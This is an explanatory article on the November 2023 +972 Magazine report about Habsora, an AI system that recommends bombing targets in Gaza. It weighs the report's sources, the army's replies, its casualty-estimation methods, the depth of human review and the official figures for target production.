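# The Gospel (Habsora): the November 2023 report on AI-generated bombing targets in Gaza

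## What the report said and what it was based on

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", is an AI-based system that recommends buildings and other structures for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) to attack. A human analyst reviews its recommendations. The system became widely known through *A mass assassination factory*, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Israel's bombing of Gaza. The article appeared on 30 November 2023 in +972 Magazine, which Palestinian and Israeli journalists run together, and in its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. The title quotes a former intelligence officer on what Habsora allows the army to do. Most of the article is about Israel's broader bombing policy, and Abraham presents Habsora as one of three explanations for the scale of the destruction.

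The war was then in its eighth week. Hamas had led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October. According to the figures Abraham used, militants killed more than 840 civilians and 350 soldiers and security personnel and took about 240 people captive. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. When a temporary ceasefire began in late November, the Government Media Office in Gaza put the Palestinian dead at 14,800, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women. The office answers to the Hamas government, though +972 Magazine noted that its figures did not differ much from Israeli estimates. Gaza's Health Ministry did not separate fighters from civilians in its own counts. The Israeli army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants.

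Armies prepare for an air campaign by building a target bank, a stock of targets ready for attack before or during a war. Each target has a file recording its alleged military link and the number of civilians the army expects a strike to kill. Under the laws of war, the rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. OHCHR's *Indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks during the conflict in Gaza* (2024), the UN human rights office's study of six strikes, gives the two-part test for a building. The building must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian. Even if a building passes this test, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm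 to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule sets no fixed limit on civilian harm.

### The sources

Abraham relied mainly on anonymous testimony from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force. He also used testimony from Palestinians, casualty data from Gaza and the UN, and public statements by the IDF Spokesperson and other Israeli officials.

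Abraham told Bennett, Sagalyn and Warsi of the American broadcaster PBS that some of his seven sources were still taking part in the current operation and others had served in earlier ones, but he gave no breakdown. In Democracy Now!'s *Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), an interview from the day after publication, he discussed power targets, the army's reported term for high-rises and public buildings that it strikes largely for the effect on civilian society. He said his sources had worked on such targets before 2023 and that he had spoken to nobody who had bombed them in the current war. His reporting on power targets after 7 October therefore rests on army statements, residents' accounts and his own inference. His claims about looser limits on civilian deaths are better supported, since some of them come from people serving in the current war.

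Abraham later said in a +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a serious claim and often four or five. The article fits that practice on two of its main points. Three sources described the purpose of power targets, and five confirmed that target files for private homes give the expected number of civilian deaths. But many of the best-known lines each come from one person, and readers cannot check what that person was in a position to see. In *+972 and Local Call*, a profile from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Abraham divided his sources into whistleblowers who feel that they have committed crimes and others who see nothing wrong in what they did. He was describing his wartime reporting in general, not these seven people.

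Israeli law also requires both outlets to submit articles with new information on security matters to a military censor, who can cut passages or stop publication. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the military had vetted everything he published. The published text may therefore be incomplete, and the law forbids the outlets to disclose whether the censor removed anything. The censor's approval also does not confirm that a claim is true. According to the GIJN profile, Israeli censors blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700 others.

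### Three explanations for the destruction

Abraham's thesis was that three changes "appear to have contributed" to the destructiveness of the first weeks of the war: wider permission to bomb sites that were not distinctly military, looser limits on civilian deaths, and the use of AI to produce targets.

Some of the evidence for wider permission comes from official statements. +972 Magazine quoted the IDF Spokesperson, Daniel Hagari, as saying on 9 October that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". *IAF hits Gaza on ‘unprecedented scale’; Strip’s power plant shuts down* (The Times of Israel, 2023) reports that Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said two days later that the air force did not attack the civilian population and that there was a target behind every attack, but that it was acting "precisely and professionally but not surgically". Tishler thus conceded the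 scale of the bombing but denied that the army had stopped choosing military targets.

One source told Abraham that commanders had previously accepted dozens of civilian deaths in an attack on a senior Hamas official and now accepted hundreds. In one case the sources discussed, the military command knowingly approved the killing of hundreds of civilians in an attempt to kill a single top commander. Another source described strikes on a wide area around a mobile phone's approximate position, often because finding the exact position would have taken longer. The same source said that a senior intelligence officer had told his officers after 7 October to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible.

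Abraham's third explanation was that Habsora, by raising the number of targets, let the army bomb the homes of junior Hamas members on a scale that had not been practical before. He did not try to measure how much of the destruction came from each change, and his evidence would not have allowed it. The three changes also depend on one another. Finding homes faster would not have led to many more strikes if commanders had refused to bomb a junior member's home with his family inside, as his sources said the army usually had in the past. Abraham closed the article by attributing the policy partly to technology "like Habsora" and partly to political and military leaders who had relaxed their control over the army.

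### Four categories of target

Abraham used his sources' accounts to sort the targets that Israeli aircraft had struck into four rough categories. Tactical targets are the standard military ones, such as armed cells, weapons stores, rocket launchers, headquarters and observation posts. He noted that experts in international law regard these as legitimate if the strikes are proportionate. Underground targets are mainly the tunnels that Hamas has dug beneath Gaza's neighbourhoods, and a strike on one can bring down the houses above it. The intelligence officers he interviewed said Hamas had designed the tunnels to exploit the civilians and buildings above them. The other two categories are power targets and operatives' homes, and he thought the army had given these particular attention early in the war.

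A strike on an operative's home destroys a private residence to kill one resident whom the army suspects of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The sources told +972 Magazine that in most cases nobody conducts military activity from these houses. In a press release of 13 October, however, the IDF (2023) listed among its overnight targets the residences of senior operatives "used as military command centers". The two accounts may concern different houses, since the press release describes senior operatives and the sources mostly discussed junior ones.

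Israel had bombed the homes of Hamas leaders before this war. In 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, killing him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. In 2003, after the outcry, the army used a quarter-ton bomb against a meeting of Hamas leaders in a residential building, and the leaders escaped. During the war that began in December 2008, Yoav Gallant, then head of the army's Southern Command, said that Israel was hitting the homes of senior Hamas officials after warning their families. Abraham writes that strikes on homes had become systematic by 2014. In that year's war, 606 of the Palestinians who died belonged to families whose homes Israel had bombed. According to UN data, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members by 11 November 2023, compared with 20 families in the whole of the 2014 war.

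Abraham could not establish how often these strikes hit the person they were meant for. He wrote that the two outlets had no data on how many operatives had been killed or wounded in strikes on homes, so he relied on individual cases. One was a strike on 10 October in the Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood that killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor of the building but was not there at the time. Another was the death on 22 October of 21 members of the family of Ahmed Alnaouq, a Palestinian journalist. Abraham wrote that none of them were militants, and he disclosed that Alnaouq was a close friend and colleague. Cases like these show that the army bombed homes with no operative inside, but not how common that was.

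### Power targets

Power targets (*matarot otzem* in Hebrew) include high-rises and residential towers in city centres, and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. Three people who had planned or carried out strikes on power targets in earlier operations told Abraham that the idea was to attack Palestinian society so that civilians would put pressure on Hamas. A source who took part in earlier offensives said that the army wanted its staff to find towers in which "half a floor" had some link to Hamas, such as a spokesperson's office or a place where operatives met. The source came to see the half floor as "an excuse that allows the army to cause a lot of destruction".

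None of these people claimed that the army bombed towers in which Hamas had nothing. Another source, who had carried out such strikes, said the army would never hit a high-rise without something it could define as a military target. The army and its critics can therefore agree that Hamas had an office in a tower but disagree about whether destroying it offered enough military advantage to justify bringing down the whole building. The source who had carried out such strikes thought that in most cases it clearly did not. A different source said of the 2021 towers that the army could have hit the part connected to Hamas with more accurate weapons.

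Lawyers had already argued over this in the case of the Al-Jalaa Tower. Israel destroyed the tower, which housed the Associated Press, AFP and Al Jazeera, in May 2021. The army called it a Hamas military target, while Abraham's sources said it was a power target. *Israel, IHL, and the Al-Jalaa Tower*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, compares the views of Haque and Cox. Haque held that even if part of the tower remained a legitimate target, destroying all of it did excessive harm to civilian property. Cox doubted this, citing the army's claim that Hamas had not had time to remove all its equipment, and gave more weight to how Hamas might have used the premises later.

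Abraham traced the thinking behind power targets to the Dahiya Doctrine, which Gadi Eizenkot, a former chief of staff, developed from the 2006 war in Lebanon. The doctrine calls for overwhelming force against civilian and government infrastructure, so that the population presses an armed group to stop fighting. The link is Abraham's inference, but the army's public record in Gaza gives it some support. The army first spoke publicly of power targets at the end of the 2014 war, when it bombed four multi-storey buildings in four days. Israeli security officials said they wanted Gazans to see that "nothing is immune anymore" and wanted Hamas to accept a ceasefire. The anonymous sources said something similar nine years later. Amnesty International recorded in *Nothing is Immune* (2014) that nobody died when the four buildings were destroyed, but it judged the destruction deliberate and without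 military justification.

The army returned to power targets in November 2018, when it struck high-rises, shopping centres and the building of Al-Aqsa TV, a station affiliated with Hamas. An air force officer said then that such attacks had "a very significant effect on the other side" and that the army had killed no one. In 2021 it struck nine power targets, all high-rises. A security source told Abraham that the strikes were meant to pressure Hamas and give the Israeli public an image of victory, and that the pressure had failed because Hamas cared little about the buildings or the people in them. Human Rights Watch (2021), which investigated the strikes on four Gaza City towers that May, reported that Israel said armed groups were using the towers but had published no evidence.

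In these earlier rounds, the army attacked power targets only after the residents had left. A source with long knowledge of the tactic said emptying a tower took two to three hours. Soldiers telephoned the residents, fired warning missiles and checked drone footage to confirm that people were leaving. The source said the people who compiled these targets gave no thought to civilian deaths because they assumed the number "would always be zero".

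Abraham found signs that this rule had lapsed after 7 October. The Babel Building fell on 10 October, killing ten people. On 25 October bombs destroyed the Al-Taj residential tower in Gaza City without warning, and residents said that about 120 people were buried under it. OHCHR later verified 105 deaths in the attack, 47 of them children, and found that the army had never publicly stated its military objective. (OHCHR says the tower had seven floors, while Abraham said twelve.) On 31 October a strike without warning destroyed the Al-Mohandseen building in central Gaza, where displaced families were sheltering. This appears to be the Engineers' Building, where Human Rights Watch (2024) found that an attack had killed 106 civilians. It noted that four munitions had hit the building, which makes an accident unlikely. These later inquiries support Abraham's account of who died, but they do not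 settle whether the army had classed the buildings as power targets, which he said he was assuming.

The article cites IDF Spokesperson statements from 11 October, according to which 1,329 of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days, or 49%, were power targets. The Times of Israel, using military data from the same day, described the 1,329 as multi-storey buildings containing Hamas assets, including war rooms. In a daily summary, the IDF (2023) gave the same total of 2,687 targets and said it was striking financial and government institutions that contribute to Hamas's military operations. The dispute is about what the army hoped to achieve by hitting these places, not about the number.

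The figure of 1,329 power targets may not be directly comparable with the nine in 2021. The army reported 182 power targets in the Shuja'iyya neighbourhood and 312 in Al-Furqan, together more than a third of the total. It seems unlikely that two neighbourhoods held nearly 500 towers. The army may have widened the category or counted several targets in one building. There is some reason to suspect the second, because the IDF's press release of 13 October counted "military assets, each located in a multi-story building" rather than the buildings themselves. Even allowing generously for this, the increase over 2021 was very large.

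Abraham did not report that Habsora picked these 1,329 targets. He expressly tied the system to private homes, writing that it generates, "among other things", automatic recommendations for attacking residences where suspected operatives live. "Among other things" could include high-rises and public buildings, but no source in the article says that it does. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a guide to the army's digital tools, describes Habsora as producing lists of buildings or other structural targets, unlike Lavender, a separate system that rates people. That description would cover a tower as well as a house, but it is not evidence of how the army chose the power targets of October 2023.

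Israel again destroyed high-rise buildings in Gaza City in September and October 2025. Amnesty International's *Israel’s systematic destruction of high-rise buildings must be investigated as war crimes* (2026) documents the levelling of at least 13 multi-storey buildings after the army had told residents to leave, often within minutes. The army said that Hamas had installed intelligence equipment and observation posts in the buildings. Amnesty International found no evidence of military activity there at the time, and the army did not answer its questions. On 8 September 2025 the defence minister, Israel Katz, wrote publicly that "the roofs of the terror towers will tremble" and that Gaza would be destroyed unless Hamas freed the hostages and laid down its weapons. His threat resembles the motive that Abraham's sources had described, and it comes from a named official, but it concerns a later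 campaign and cannot prove what the army intended in October 2023.

### The army's reply

The IDF Spokesperson answered Abraham in general terms, saying that the army was committed to international law and attacked military targets, not civilians. The spokesperson said that Hamas placed its operatives and military assets among the population, fought from hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities, and used civilians as human shields. The spokesperson also said that the army gave individual warnings when circumstances allowed, and that it had held more than 25,000 live phone conversations with people at or near targets, in addition to millions of recorded calls, text messages and leaflets.

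The spokesperson did not address the outlets' questions about specific attacks, so the reply leaves the Babel, Al-Taj and Al-Mohandseen strikes unexplained. Abraham told Bennett and colleagues that the army had not directly disputed his findings. Tishler had confirmed that the army no longer used "roof knocking", a small first strike that warns residents to get out, "where there is an enemy". He said the method was for limited rounds of fighting, not war.

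Abraham's sources backed part of what the army said. Several said that Hamas deliberately endangers civilians and tries to stop them from evacuating, and two said that its leaders understand that they gain legitimacy when Israel kills civilians. According to OHCHR, the law requires armed groups to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, but an attacker remains bound by distinction and proportionality even when they fail to do this.

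## How Habsora turned intelligence into a target

Israel keeps its target files secret, so no outsider can trace the steps from the first piece of intelligence to the bombing of a particular house in Gaza, such as one where a suspected junior member of Hamas lives with his family. The army has described the rules its staff must follow, and anonymous officers and soldiers have described what they did. Outside experts have filled some of the gaps by inference.

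### Collecting and sorting the data

The army has not disclosed exactly what data Habsora uses. The IDF (2024) explanation of its data tools, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, lists sources that may help identify any target but does not specify which go into Habsora. The sources include satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, human sources, sensors in the air and on the ground, enemy documents and public information. The IDF does state that its tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised.

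Outside experts had offered a similar list earlier. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, quoted Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States. Misztal thought the likely inputs were mobile phone messages, satellite imagery, drone footage and even seismic sensors. A year later the Washington Post, which had interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems, reported much the same inputs and added phone numbers, social media profiles, known contacts and chat groups. In the case of the house, the army would presumably need information from these sources that ties the man to both Hamas and the address.

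Other systems collect and sort the data first, according to Tal Mimran, a law lecturer at the Hebrew University who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting in earlier operations. In *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications, he said a system known as the Alchemist collects information, the Fire Factory sorts it into categories, and Habsora turns the result into proposed targets.

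The actual process may be less orderly than this sequence suggests. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), which Mimran wrote with three colleagues, also assigns the Fire Factory later tasks, such as calculating how much ammunition a strike needs and prioritizing targets. The Washington Post described Habsora as an umbrella system over hundreds of predictive algorithms, which analysts could query. On that account, it works partly like a search tool, and analysts may begin with their own questions.

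### Matching against known examples

The army has not published Habsora's algorithm, so any account of how it works is partly guesswork. The general technique is pattern-matching. Engineers give a program data on sites the army already considers military, and the program calculates which features those sites share. It then scores other sites by how closely they resemble the known ones. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that such models give a likelihood rather than a yes or no. Someone must therefore decide how high the likelihood has to be before an analyst reviews a site. The army has not said what threshold it uses for Habsora.

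Human Rights Watch thinks Habsora probably uses a variant called positive unlabeled learning, in which the program starts with some confirmed examples and a much larger number of unclassified cases. The group bases this on a February 2023 presentation in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for finding suspected militants, and it concedes that less is known about Habsora. If the group is right, a high score for the house would mean only that the data on it resemble the data on known targets, not that the man belongs to Hamas or that the house has any military use.

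Some patterns are much better evidence than others. A former officer told the Washington Post about an algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. He said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. The fabric is a physical sign of a military object, and an analyst can look for it in the photograph. A family home usually has no such sign. It is alleged to have a military link because of who lives there, so a recommendation to strike it can be no better than the army's information about that person and his address.

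Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and one person told the Post that the unit's software also could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. Mimran told AFCEA that at some points the systems apply plain if/then rules rather than statistical methods.

### What the system recommended

The IDF and its former staff describe Habsora's output differently. The IDF says the system suggests that analysts focus their research on physical objects that are more likely to have a military affiliation. The sources who spoke to +972 Magazine said it recommends attacks. One said that Habsora handled amounts of data that "tens of thousands of intelligence officers could not process" and recommended sites for bombing in real time. A research lead and a proposal to bomb require very different amounts of work from the analyst. The IDF's own wording has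 also varied, since its statement of 2 November 2023 referred to automatic tools that "produce targets".

For the imagined house, Habsora would produce a recommendation naming the building as the home of a suspected operative. The sources said such homes became so prominent because most senior Hamas officials go into the tunnels when a war begins, and a system like Habsora made it possible to find the homes of relatively junior members instead.

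It is less clear what else Habsora recommended. Mimran told Brumfiel that the targets could range from individual fighters to rocket launchers and command posts, which is broader than the army's "physical objects". Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, also includes tunnels and power targets, although Abraham had expressly tied the system only to homes.

### The analyst's review

Under the rules the IDF describes, nobody may identify a target from Habsora's suggestion alone. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, using the sources behind it and any other relevant information. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's conclusion, and an operational commander decides separately whether to strike. People familiar with the target bank told the Washington Post that analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources,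 and that a senior officer and a military lawyer validated each target before it entered the bank.

A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that Habsora had enabled a "mass assassination factory". He said the "emphasis is on quantity and not on quality", and that a person checked every target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". A source who had worked in the Targets Directorate, which the army set up in 2019 to produce targets faster with AI, also compared the work to a factory. The source said that staff prepared targets automatically and followed a checklist, with "no time to delve deep into the target", and that they felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

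The former officer and the army agree that a human looks at each target, but they disagree about how thorough the look was. Even a quick look might satisfy a rule that requires a human decision. By "quality", the officer may have meant that many recommendations were wrong, or that they were right but led to people of little military importance. The second reading fits the other testimony about junior operatives at least as well as the first. He gave no figure for either.

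The Washington Post later reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target factory early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. These times cover both Habsora and Lavender, so they do not show how long it typically took to review a building. An analyst could do real research in five hours, but in three minutes would have little chance to re-examine the sources behind a recommendation, let alone look for new ones.

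Mimran and his colleagues at the Lieber Institute reject the "factory" label, arguing that it misunderstands how armies work and what AI can do, since Habsora only supports decisions and commanders can disregard it. But they also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which they think is hard to avoid in heavy fighting. Mimran told AFCEA that this bias can take hold because an officer who departs from the system has to explain why. If the officer also feels judged by the number of targets produced, as the Targets Directorate source did, that adds to the pressure to accept the system's recommendations.

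Mimran nevertheless sees a benefit for civilians. He told AFCEA that human teams run out of good targets after three or four weeks of war and settle for weaker intelligence, while Habsora's 200th target is as good as its first. He offered no data for this claim, which would be a strong argument for the system if true. The targets could also be consistently poor, and he acknowledged to Brumfiel that systematic misidentification would create a "whole new level of problems".

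Ben Daniel (2026), in the +972 Magazine essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when there are thousands of targets, a human signature on each one reveals very little about who is being killed or why. He is right at least about what outsiders can learn, since a signature looks the same whether the review took three minutes or five hours. Senior commanders may have had a similar problem. According to the Washington Post, analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not disclose whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander who wanted to take extra care with machine-generated leads could not have identified them.

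### The target file and the civilian limit

If the analyst and the approving officer accept the recommendation, the house gets a target file that includes a collateral damage estimate, the number of civilians expected to die. One of the sources told +972 Magazine that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", staff could act on every target file with an estimate of five or fewer.

A hypothetical example shows how raising this limit affects expected civilian deaths. Suppose the target bank holds ten houses, with expected civilian deaths of 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 16, 20 and 35. A limit of 5 permits strikes on four houses, with 12 expected deaths in total. If commanders raise the limit to 20, nine houses qualify and the total rises to 76, even though Habsora has found no new houses and its software hasn't changed. The number of permitted strikes slightly more than doubles, but expected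 deaths rise more than sixfold because each newly permitted strike is expected to kill more civilians than any strike the old limit allowed.

The army loosened its limits after 7 October. Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports a New York Times finding that mid-ranking officers gained the authority to strike a wide range of military targets when up to 20 civilians were at risk. The army told the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. The limits of 5 and 20 come from different reports and may not belong to the same rule, so they do not prove that a single directive raised the limit directly from 5 to 20.

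It is also disputed whether a file under the limit was effectively approved already. A security official who had taken part in earlier operations told +972 Magazine that a house marked Collateral Damage 5 was not always approved then, and only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there, so being under the limit was not enough. He believed the army could now mark the home of any Hamas military operative. The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category and says its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every attack. The source's phrase "we can act on all target files" sounds like approval by category, but he may have meant only that those files could go forward for a decision.

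The army says it estimates collateral damage to limit it. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026) quotes a cyber intelligence expert, Matías Rott, as saying that if a bomb from one direction would put a neighbouring building in the blast area, planners can attack from the side that faces open ground. Making an estimate is therefore not evidence that the army wanted to kill civilians. The important questions are how many deaths commanders would accept and whether the estimate was accurate.

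### Estimating who was still inside

One of Abraham's sources said the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home", but later accounts of the method make that hard to believe. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis based on press reports, explains that the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. Intelligence officers then assumed that the residents of a building had left at the same rate as their neighbours. If half of a neighbourhood seemed to have left, a building that normally housed ten people would count as housing five.

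Under a limit of five civilian deaths, that calculation could determine whether the army may bomb the imagined house. If ten civilians normally live there and the army expects a strike to kill everyone inside, the house is over the limit. If half the neighbourhood's phones go quiet, the estimate falls to five and the house qualifies, even if all ten people are still at home. An estimate that is too low therefore has the same effect as a higher limit, without anyone having to order the limit raised.

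The estimate might be too low for several reasons. Phones go silent when the power or the network fails, and young children do not carry them. Displaced people crowd together, so one house may fill up while the rest of the street empties. Human Rights Watch found apparent military data that the army seems to have put online by mistake. Its population figures for the 620 blocks matched a ten-year-old census. Just Security expects the army to defend a rough estimate as better than none in the first days of the war, but replies that Israel had drones over Gaza around the clock and could often have checked a particular building.

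A soldier described one version of the method to the Washington Post. His unit had orders to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated from phones how many people were in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. The program displayed the result as a red, yellow or green light. Green meant an occupancy of 25% or less, which was enough to send the building to a commander for a decision. A block that normally housed 40 people could therefore be marked green with ten still inside. The soldier was stunned by how simple the analysis was. He thought that without AI the army might have called people to see whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

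It is unclear whether Habsora was used for these estimates. +972 Magazine wrote that systems like it helped officers calculate casualties, while the Post described separate data-mining software.

### Delivery to the forces

According to Brumfiel's summary of the army's post of 2 November 2023, the Targets Directorate could send targets to the air force and navy, and directly to ground forces through an app called "Pillar of Fire", which commanders carry on military smartphones and other devices. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* (2023) describes another app, "Benji", which assigns a bomb, missile or shell to each target.

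These links can make an attack very fast. Ynetnews reported that a sensor detected a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile, and a jet struck the squad within six minutes. The article does not say whether Habsora was involved. A house does not move, so its file can stay in the target bank. Former intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the army attacked operatives' homes when the operatives went inside.

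### How much was automatic

In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Noah Sylvia doubted that Habsora could do everything the press had attributed to it. It would have to combine many kinds of data, weigh the reliability of each item and build a usable target while estimating civilian deaths. He thought it much more likely that software pointed out areas of interest and humans created the targets, partly because he expected commanders to distrust a machine with that much of the work and to want several people to check it. The Washington Post later reported three-minute reviews, which weakens that part of his argument, but its description of analysts querying Habsora fits the rest of his view quite well.

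"Automatic" could therefore mean that the software points to a house and an analyst spends hours building the case for or against targeting it, which resembles the army's account. It could also mean that the software supplies most of the case and the analyst works down a checklist, which resembles the account from the Targets Directorate source. Both may have happened, depending on the week, the unit and the target.

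The number of recommendations that analysts rejected would help to show which was more common. A high number would support the army's claim of independent review, but a low number would be harder to interpret, since analysts might be approving good recommendations or accepting bad ones without proper scrutiny. The army has said that it aims for a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and the analyst's, according to RUSI. It has not said what happens when the two disagree, and it has not published a rejection rate. Misztal's group found that the army had not kept the data on targets that its analysts discarded, so it may not have a rejection rate for the version it used in 2021.

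## What the army said about the number of targets

For years before the war, the army told the public how many targets it could produce. Much of Abraham's evidence for mass production came from army commanders, who had presented it as an achievement, although his sources meant "factory" as a criticism.

### Running out of targets

Intelligence officers who served in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the air force bombed 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) explains that the army built its target bank in peacetime. Once a war began, it either hit the best targets in the first days or found that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had moved their people and weapons. The army could locate rocket crews when they fired, but finding a new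 command centre took much more intelligence work.

The Targets Directorate was meant to solve this problem, according to RUSI. Aviv Kochavi ordered its creation when he became chief of staff. IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (March 2019) reported that the directorate's centre had been working for about a month and was giving priority to the south, to prepare for fighting in Gaza. In an announcement carried by Israel National News, the army listed a higher rate of target acquisition among the directorate's goals and said that military intelligence would use machine learning to find targets. The head of military intelligence, Tamir Hayman, added that "along with the quantity, our job is to not disappoint in quality".

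The directorate did not immediately end the shortage. Zitun's *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit* reported that, on the 11th day of the May 2021 war, military intelligence officials said the army had almost emptied its target bank for Gaza. The army had already hit most of the significant targets prepared in advance and was using AI, among other methods, to create new ones.

### A hundred targets a day

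Kochavi gave the best-known figures after he retired, in a 2023 Ynetnews interview, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, but in May 2021 "this machine" produced 100 new ones a day, and the army attacked half of them. Abraham quoted the first two figures but not the third. Kochavi did not explain why the army did not attack the other half. Commanders may have lacked time or aircraft, or thought the targets unimportant, so the 50% does not measure how many targets were wrong.

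Kochavi's "machine" was the whole directorate, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers with AI tools. The Washington Post later presented his numbers as a comparison of output before and after the Gospel, but he had not mentioned that system.

His comparison also makes the effect of AI look larger than it probably was. Going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold increase, but it compares a year of peace with days of war, when fighters expose themselves by moving and firing. Fifty a year also cannot have been the army's full supply, because it struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014, which would have taken a century to prepare at that rate. Other official comparisons give much smaller, though still large, increases. In JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022), Kochavi said the army now identified as many targets in a month or two as it once had in a year, an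 increase of six to twelve times. The Jerusalem Post, which visited the target bank in the spring of 2023, reported that the unit had gone from approving 10 targets in ten days to approving about 100 in the same time, a tenfold increase.

Accounts of Habsora's own output in 2021 are lower still. Brumfiel reported that about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that operation came from the Gospel. At Kochavi's rate, the directorate would have produced that many in two days. Mimran similarly thought Habsora and its associated systems could suggest around 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, while a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 in 300 days. According to the Washington Post, a commander in Unit 8200 said in a talk that the army had used data science to hit 450 targets. Ahronheim, in *The IDF at the Forefront of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted another officer who spoke only of "hundreds".

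These numbers can all be true if they count different things. If Kochavi's rate held for all 11 days, the directorate created 1,100 targets and the army attacked 550 of them. Data science may have contributed to 450 of those, and Habsora may have supplied 200. Nobody in the army has confirmed this reading. Even the figure of 200 is uncertain, because Brumfiel describes it in one place as the number of targets the system identified and in another as the number Israel struck. If the army struck all 200, Habsora supplied about 13% of the targets hit in 2021.

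A senior officer in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post in 2023 that AI allowed the army for the first time to generate targets faster than it attacked them, as +972 Magazine reported. Bob (2023) also wrote in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters* that the staff could confirm a new target in three minutes instead of 24 hours, and that the army could double its target bank during a conflict. The officer's claim does not fit the 2021 war as a whole, when the army struck about 136 targets a day and generated 100 new ones. He may have been describing what the directorate could do by 2023, or comparing new targets only with the strikes on those targets.

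### The statement of 2 November 2023

The army described Habsora publicly on the 27th day of the war, four weeks before Abraham's article appeared. It said the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in +972 Magazine's translation. A senior intelligence official said the targets were for precise strikes that caused great damage to the enemy and "minimal damage to non-combatants". Van der Hoeven reports in *AI picks targets in Gaza war* that the army also said its "target factory" had been working around the clock and its forces had carried out hundreds of attacks "in an instant". The army had therefore used the word "factory" before Abraham published the same comparison from his sources. According to The Washington Post, the release was set to dramatic music and included a video of buildings exploding.

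The official's promise of minimal damage is hard to test. According to UN data, 11,078 Palestinians had been killed by 11 November, but the army has not published how many people died in strikes that Habsora recommended, or what damage it would have counted as minimal.

Hagari, the army's spokesperson, had described the bombing very differently on 9 October, when he said that the emphasis was on damage and not on accuracy. +972 Magazine quotes only that sentence, in English and without context, so it is weak evidence of the army's targeting rules. He may have meant that the army was choosing heavier bombs or accepting wider destruction around its targets, rather than that it did not care what it hit. The statement of 2 November also concerns a later stage, after ground troops had entered Gaza. But it is difficult to accept that statement and Hagari's remark, which is less flattering to the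 army, as descriptions of one consistent policy.

Later accounts differ on whether the army had identified or attacked the 12,000 targets in the November announcement. The evidence strongly suggests that it had attacked them. The Ynetnews headline uses "identified", but the article describes strikes, as do The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI* and Defense Mirror's *Over 12,000 Targets in Gaza Attacked*. The army's running totals also fit this reading. It reported strikes on more than 11,000 targets on 1 November, according to Malay Mail's *Israeli army says it hit 11,000 Gaza ‘terror targets’ since war’s start* (2023), and on more than 15,000 by 10 November in the IDF's *Operational Update* (2023).

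The Washington Post wrote that the army had announced that the Gospel "helped it bomb 12,000 targets". That should not be taken to mean that Habsora found all 12,000. The total includes targets from before the war, and the number of new ones the army reported at the time was far smaller. The Times of Israel wrote that the targets centre had identified some 1,200 during the ground offensive, which had begun the week before. Defense Mirror quotes the army as saying that it had "criminalized" about 1,200 targets "during the fighting", which could mean the whole war. (The odd verb is probably a literal translation of the Hebrew term for classifying something as a target.)

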